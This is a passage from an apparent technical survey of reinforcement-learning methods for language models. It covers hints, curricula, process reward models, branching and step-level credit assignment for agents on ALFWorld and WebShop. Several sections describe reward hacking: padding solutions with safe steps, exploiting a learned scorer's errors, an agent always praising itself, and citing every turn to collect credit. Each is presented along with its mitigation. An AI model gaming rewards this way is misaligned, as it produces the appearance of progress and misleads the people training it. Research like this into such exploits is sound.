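A hint can raise the success rate without changing the reward. If showing the model part of a solution raises the rate from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures rises from 0.8 to 83 per cent. Go-Explore used a similar idea when it started training near the end of a recorded route. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in training on 64,000 questions, with eight attempts at a time, many questions went for long stretches without a correct solution, especially with a weaker model.

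The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model whose developers added partial solution sketches to hard questions and revealed less of each sketch as the model improved. They report that the hints gradually raised performance. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes hints from a failed attempt and a reference solution, but only for questions where every attempt in the group has failed. Because the model being trained could learn to rely on hints instead of solving problems, the method scores each hint on whether it produces some successes and whether what the model learns from it should carry over to the question without the hint.

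Another remedy is to start with easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The approach works only if skills carry over from one problem to the next. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures rises to 34 per cent. For programming problems, partial credit can serve the same purpose, as it did for Sun and colleagues.

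DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, avoids wasting part of each batch on groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. It discards those groups and samples more questions until the batch is full, but a question that the model never solves still stays out of training. Yue and colleagues found that this filtering took three to six times as many samples per batch. DAPO had the highest pass@1 on their test set of problems from outside the training source, but only by 0.2 points. Its pass@256 on the competition problems was lower than the base model's.

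Other methods try to keep the model's attempts varied. The NVIDIA team raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.4. A token's probability can then rise from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent in one round, instead of to 1.2 per cent. The higher limit helps unusual choices more than common ones. The team also sampled more randomly, but found that this only delayed the loss of variety.

The two groups disagree about the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Yue and colleagues found that the penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. NVIDIA's team found the penalty helpful, perhaps because they started from a model that already reasoned well and regularly replaced the reference with a newer copy of the model being trained.

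Chen and colleagues used their analysis to design a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It gives most weight to questions with few or no successes and skips those the model nearly always answers correctly. They combined it with an earlier technique that reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3, so that mistakes count for more.

| Percentage solved | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
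|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of GRPO's gain on a single attempt without the loss over many attempts. Its lead over the base model on AIME is only three problems out of 30. The earlier technique alone matched the base model's 53.3 per cent on that test. Stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 also recovered part of the loss on most of the test sets.

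Novelty bonuses like those used for Atari games are harder to apply to text because almost every long solution is a sequence of tokens that the model has never written before. A bonus based only on counting sequences would reward new wording as much as a new idea. Computing a useful bonus requires detecting when two solutions use the same method.

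## Credit for single steps in language-model reasoning and agent tasks, 2022 to 2026

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, and a solution to an AIME problem can run to 23,000 tokens. Episodes are even longer for language-model agents, which work in turns, each consisting of a model response and a result from a tool or website. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a setup on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs, with episodes averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an episode fails because of one wrong command on the third turn, training also makes the good commands on the other 63 turns less likely.

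The survey estimates that an episode of 100 turns makes the signal-to-noise ratio for each action about 100 times worse, though it also states that there is no universal multiplier. The estimate fits an episode in which all 100 turns matter equally. Each turn then has about a tenth of the effect of a single decisive turn, and detecting an effect a tenth as large takes 100 times as many episodes. If only one turn matters, the other 99 add no noise to its credit, but they receive random credit themselves, like the nine idle pulls in Machine C.

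### Scores for reasoning steps

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome rewards with process rewards, which score intermediate steps, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Outcome feedback was enough to make wrong final answers rare, and it needed fewer labels, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. The researchers recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete test of the result, and process feedback for most others.

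At first, people labelled the steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure in which an annotator marks the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that rules out a correct answer unless the model revises it. All earlier steps count as correct and all later ones as incorrect. A model trained on these labels to score new steps is called a process reward model.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a process reward model, which checks each step separately, to pick the best of many finished solutions. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with first showing that such checking improves mathematical reasoning. Their dataset, PRM800K, relied on human experts, an approach *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as costly and hard to scale.

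Math-Shepherd, a method from Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced the experts with repeated attempts by the model. The model finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the score is 0.75. OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error, so a solution with 32 steps needs about five tests instead of 32.

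These automatic scores measure one particular model's chance of success. If a strong model usually recovers from an arithmetic slip, the slip scores well. A correct but difficult approach may score badly because the model rarely finishes it.

A step's credit can then be the change it makes in the chance of success. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
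| Start | 0.40 | – |
| Chooses a suitable method | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Restates the problem | 0.70 | 0 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Finds and corrects the mistake | 0.65 | +0.55 |
| Gives the right answer | 1.00 | +0.35 |

The credits add up to 0.60, the difference between the result and the starting chance of success. RUDDER's rewards add up in the same way. Making a mistake and then correcting it therefore earns no extra credit, and neither does restating the problem ten times.

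### Gaming the step scores

Rewarding each step's score, instead of the change in score, encourages the model to pad its solution with safe steps. Four steps that score 0.9 each earn 3.6 in total, and ten earn 9. PURE, a 2025 method that the survey describes, instead values a solution by the worst step still to come. If that step scores 0.2, adding good steps does not raise the value.

Neither remedy helps if the scorer is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is hard to exploit, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using a learned judge of steps makes exploitation possible again. Scorers can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem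 Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models typically did not generalize to problems harder than those in the standard GSM8K and MATH sets. Language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

Guo and colleagues tried process rewards while developing DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and human labels did not scale. They also expected the model to exploit flaws in a learned scorer, which they would have to keep retraining. They considered process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale training.

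### Branching from the middle of a solution

*VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of an intermediate point in a solution without a learned scorer. During training, the model writes K new continuations from that point, and their average reward replaces the output of PPO's value network. It uses the same kind of sampling as Math-Shepherd, but on the current model's own solutions, so there is no fixed scorer to exploit.

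Suppose four of eight continuations succeed when started just before a step, and one of eight succeeds when started just after it. The step's credit is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. Its standard error is about 0.21, so eight continuations from each point give only moderate evidence that the step was bad. With 32 continuations from each point and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 0.11.

Sampling eight continuations at each of 20 steps requires 160 continuations for one solution and 1,280 for a group of eight. If the average continuation covers half a solution, the group requires generating as much text as 640 full solutions. According to the survey, VinePPO did better than the PPO baselines on GSM8K and MATH in its own study. Segment policy optimization, a 2025 method, branches only between longer segments of the reasoning to reduce the computation.

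Branching works for text because a program can restart the model from any point by giving it the text up to that point. For an agent, the program must also restore the files, the browser or the database. According to the survey, this can take seconds to minutes each time, and a live website may have changed in the meantime. AgentPRM, a process reward model for agents, therefore uses temporal-difference learning to estimate values. Its developers reported eight times the sample efficiency of training on labels from repeated continuations.

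*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO's learned value network ranks actions less accurately the further they are from the end of an episode. The researchers took points from agents' episodes, sampled several possible next actions at each point and continued the episode to its end several times from each action. They then compared the network's ranking of the actions with the results. For the most distant decisions, the network's accuracy approached that of random guessing. Errors in the value network can therefore ruin the credit for early actions even when its predictions of the return are still partly accurate.

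SCALE adds a second output to the value network that predicts whether the task will succeed. An action receives extra credit if it raises this prediction, and the weight of that credit depends on how accurate the predictions are. If 30 per cent of episodes succeed, for example, always predicting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.21, so the extra credit counts only when the network's error is below 0.21. SCALE raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over other methods across five sets of agent tasks.

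### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Most of the agent methods are tested in ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks through text commands, such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that matches a description and buys it. GACA, the method from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used limits of 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

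The same situation often recurs when an agent attempts a household task eight times. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds these repeated states and compares the actions taken from them. *State2State* (2026) gives its combined advantage as

A = A_episode + ωA_step

where the first term is the usual comparison of whole episodes and ω sets the weight of the comparison within a state. The method needs no value network and no extra continuations.

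Suppose the agent reaches a closed fridge while holding the tomato in four of the eight episodes. With a discount factor of 0.95, success four steps later is worth 0.81, and success ten steps later is worth 0.60.

| Action at the fridge | What followed | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open it | Success after 4 steps | 0.81 | +0.77 |
| Open it | Success after 4 steps | 0.81 | +0.77 |
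| Walk to the sink | Success after 10 steps | 0.60 | +0.13 |
| Walk to the sink | Failure | 0 | −1.67 |

Opening the fridge gets more credit in this comparison, and the detour in the third episode gets little even though that episode succeeded. But each action has only two examples, so one lucky or unlucky episode could reverse the result. GiGPO also treats two states as the same if their latest observations match, even if the agent acted differently beforehand.

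The method needs states that recur. In a written proof, the state is all the text so far, so two solutions rarely share a state beyond the first few words. Machine A has the same problem.

GACA adjusts the balance between the episode comparison and the step comparison at every step. It gives the step comparison more weight when the model's response was improbable relative to the other responses in the episode, on the assumption that the model had real alternatives there. In tests on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the episode comparison alone reached a success rate of 85.9 per cent and the step comparison alone 84.6. An equal mixture reached 93.1, and the adaptive one 96.9. When the researchers shuffled the weighting scores among the steps of each episode, success fell to 88.5 per cent.

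This is better evidence than a comparison with published scores, because only the weighting changed. However, GACA's developers trained one model of each size and reported its best checkpoint, so the results do not show how much scores would vary between training runs.

### Hindsight for language-model agents

Hindsight credit assignment compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. The original method had to train a separate network for this. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that uses the language model itself instead. HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the prompt and calculates the probability the model then gives each action the agent took. This needs only one pass over existing text, which took 8.3 per cent of training time.

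HCAPO's ratio for an action is

ρₜ = π_hind(aₜ) / average of π_hind over the episode

where π_hind is the typical probability of the action's tokens once the model knows the outcome. The program limits this ratio to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted final reward. It then compares the result across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

Dividing by an average makes this only a rough version of the hindsight formula. Suppose the model takes a routine action with probability 0.95 whether or not it is given the outcome, but giving it the outcome raises the probability of a decisive action from 0.2 to 0.6. The correct ratios are 1 and 3. If the episode's average is 0.8, HCAPO's ratios are 1.19 and 0.75, so the routine action gets more credit than the decisive one. The score may still help identify wasted steps, since the model assigns them low probability when given the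 outcome. In WebShop, HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps per episode, and GRPO's took 7.8.

The survey proves with a small example that even a perfect reader of the record could not always assign credit correctly. A website has two hidden versions, and the agent always happens to press the button that suits the version it is on, so it succeeds every time. One of the two buttons works on both versions and the other on only one, but the records would look the same whichever button worked on both. No method that reads only the text and the results can therefore tell which button is better. Restoring the site to its earlier state and pressing the other button would show which one is better.

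Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, estimate the hindsight ratio by counting. They assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. If Φ(s) is that chance, the ratio becomes

ρ(s, a) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

In Machine C, pulling the left lever first raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, so the ratio is 1.2, as in the earlier calculation.

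GraphHCA estimates Φ by merging identical states from all eight episodes into one map. A success has a value of 1, a failure has a value of 0, and every other state has 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. If a state led twice to a state with a value of 0.8 and once to a failure, its value is 0.95 × (2/3) × 0.8 = 0.51, so failed episodes also contribute to the estimates. The credit for an action is the logarithm of the ratio, and GraphHCA compares this credit with that of other actions from the same state.

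All those actions share the same Φ(s), so ranking them by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the value of the next state. Under these assumptions, hindsight credit amounts to an ordinary value function, and any advantage must come from how well the method estimates that function. An ablation supports this, since success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7 to 90.1 per cent when Zhu and colleagues valued each state by its best continuation instead of the average. GraphGPO, an earlier method that scores actions by the shortest known route to success, reached 91.0 per cent.

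The table compares success rates in per cent for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method and comparison | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in the HCAPO paper | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, in the HCAPO paper | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, in the GraphHCA paper | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
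| GiGPO, in the GraphHCA paper | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

In both the HCAPO and GraphHCA papers, GiGPO and the paper's new method beat GRPO in every column, usually by a wide margin. The ranking of the step-level methods is much less certain. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is less than one point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. The GraphHCA paper gives the same figures for HCAPO as the HCAPO paper, but different figures for GRPO. As a result, on WebShop with the larger model, HCAPO beats GRPO by 7.7 points in the HCAPO paper and loses to it by 1.6 in the GraphHCA paper.

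Training length also affects the comparison. GraphHCA's results were measured after 150 updates. After the same number of updates, GACA's smaller model had reached 92.2 per cent on ALFWorld, and GACA's score of 96.9 per cent came at update 275.

### Signals from a teacher or from the model itself

On-policy distillation gives credit for every token without waiting for the result. The model being trained, the student, writes its own solution, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

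log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student chose a token with probability 0.5, the reward is −3.9 when the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.01 and 0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. Because each token gets its own reward, the student learns where it went wrong even if every attempt fails.

Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher model's predictions at each token of its own output, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 per cent and used about ten times as many GPU hours. The comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The training signal also measures agreement with the teacher, so it penalises better reasoning that the teacher would not have produced.

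Self-distillation needs no stronger model, because the same model acts as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt such as a correct solution or an error message. HCAPO does something similar with the outcome. A teacher that has seen the answer may favour jumping straight to it, which a student without the answer has no basis for doing, so some methods also keep the outcome reward. According to the survey, SC-GRPO uses verified attempts to decide how much each token should count in the update, and OPID adds distilled skills to the outcome advantage.

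*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a short judgement of its progress before each action. A positive judgement earns 0.1 points, a negative one loses 0.1, and a neutral one earns nothing. An agent could easily game this reward by always praising itself, which over 50 actions would earn 5 points even if it failed a task that gives 1 point for success. The researchers therefore gave no reward for the judgements during the first 40 training steps, phased it in over the next ten, and withdrew it between steps 70 and 80.

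On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 86.7 per cent with GRPO alone. Writing the judgements without any reward for them raised this to 91.4, and adding the temporary reward raised it to 96.9. On WebShop, writing the judgements without the reward raised success from 71.9 to 77.3 per cent, and adding the reward raised it only to 78.1. Part of the benefit therefore came from better decisions during the task rather than from dividing the credit more finely.

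*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns step-level credit using summaries that the agent already writes. When a long search fills the agent's memory, the agent replaces the record with a summary, with instructions to cite the turns that contained important evidence. If the episode succeeds, the cited turns receive extra credit.

A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the program checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two turns as matching if their searches found mostly the same documents. In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets further credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited a match. If a failed attempt also cited a match, the turn loses its extra credit. In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets more blame only if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited a match.

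On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require many searches, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Self-Credit scored 37.0 points higher than the untrained model and 8.5 points higher than with the strongest other training method. The 8.5-point gain is the better measure of the new idea, because the 37.0-point gain includes the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. It amounts to about seven of the 83 test questions. The lead over the strongest other method was 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model, 4.9 on the research questions of GAIA and 4.7 on those of xBench-DeepSearch. Ablations showed that the adjustment for failed attempts was particularly important. The method assumes that each turn contributes independently to the result, which is doubtful when one search supplies the words for the next.

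### Missing repetitions and unequal budgets

By the end of July 2026, the survey included 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, 56 of which proposed a method for it. The survey does not rank the methods because the papers use different models, data and computing budgets, and few of those on agents share a benchmark. The results for GRPO on WebShop show that even a shared benchmark is not enough to rank methods.

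The survey also audited 42 of the papers in full. Only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning, and 9 of 27 on agents or groups of agents, repeated training to measure how much the results varied. Another 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the shares may differ in the rest of the field.

Repeating training runs matters because their results vary widely. In the HCAPO paper, GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model has a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three runs on ALFWorld. If two methods were equally good and each varied that much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a gain of 4 or 5 points from one run of each would be very weak evidence that one method is better.

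Of the 42 papers, 39 used an ablation to check that their credit method mattered, so finer credit probably often helps in the setting where its developers tested it. It is still unclear which method is best. It is also unclear whether the gains carry over to much larger models, since most of the agents in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Finer credit or more episodes

Computing power used to assign credit could instead be used to run more episodes, and the survey found no paper that systematically compares the two. Several of the agent methods add hardly any computation. GraphHCA's credit calculations take 0.14 seconds of a training iteration that lasts more than 200 seconds, and GACA's take 0.09 seconds out of 372. Both methods reuse episodes that the agent has already completed, so even a small improvement would justify the calculations.

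Branching uses computing power that could otherwise run more complete episodes. On Machine C, it would be wasteful, because 200 complete episodes give about 100 examples of each lever at all ten pulls, and getting the same number by branching at each pull separately would take 2,000 continuations. Branching becomes more attractive when situations do not recur, as in long written solutions, because a step then can't be compared with the same situation in another episode. It also helps when earlier luck varies a lot, since all continuations from one point share the same past.

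With branching, as with GRPO, a model learns almost nothing from a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, because eight continuations from most points will all fail. Hints, easier problems or a teacher's scores are a better use of computing in such cases.

Cutting gradient updates can save little training time. CARL, a method that trains only on the actions where the model was most uncertain, matched full training with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. But in GraphHCA's measurements, running the episodes took 184 seconds per iteration and updating the model took 25, so cutting the update time by 72 per cent would shorten that iteration by about 8 per cent.

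A fair comparison would keep the model, tasks and total compute fixed, and vary only the share of compute used for credit assignment. Of the 42 audited papers, 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of their baselines.
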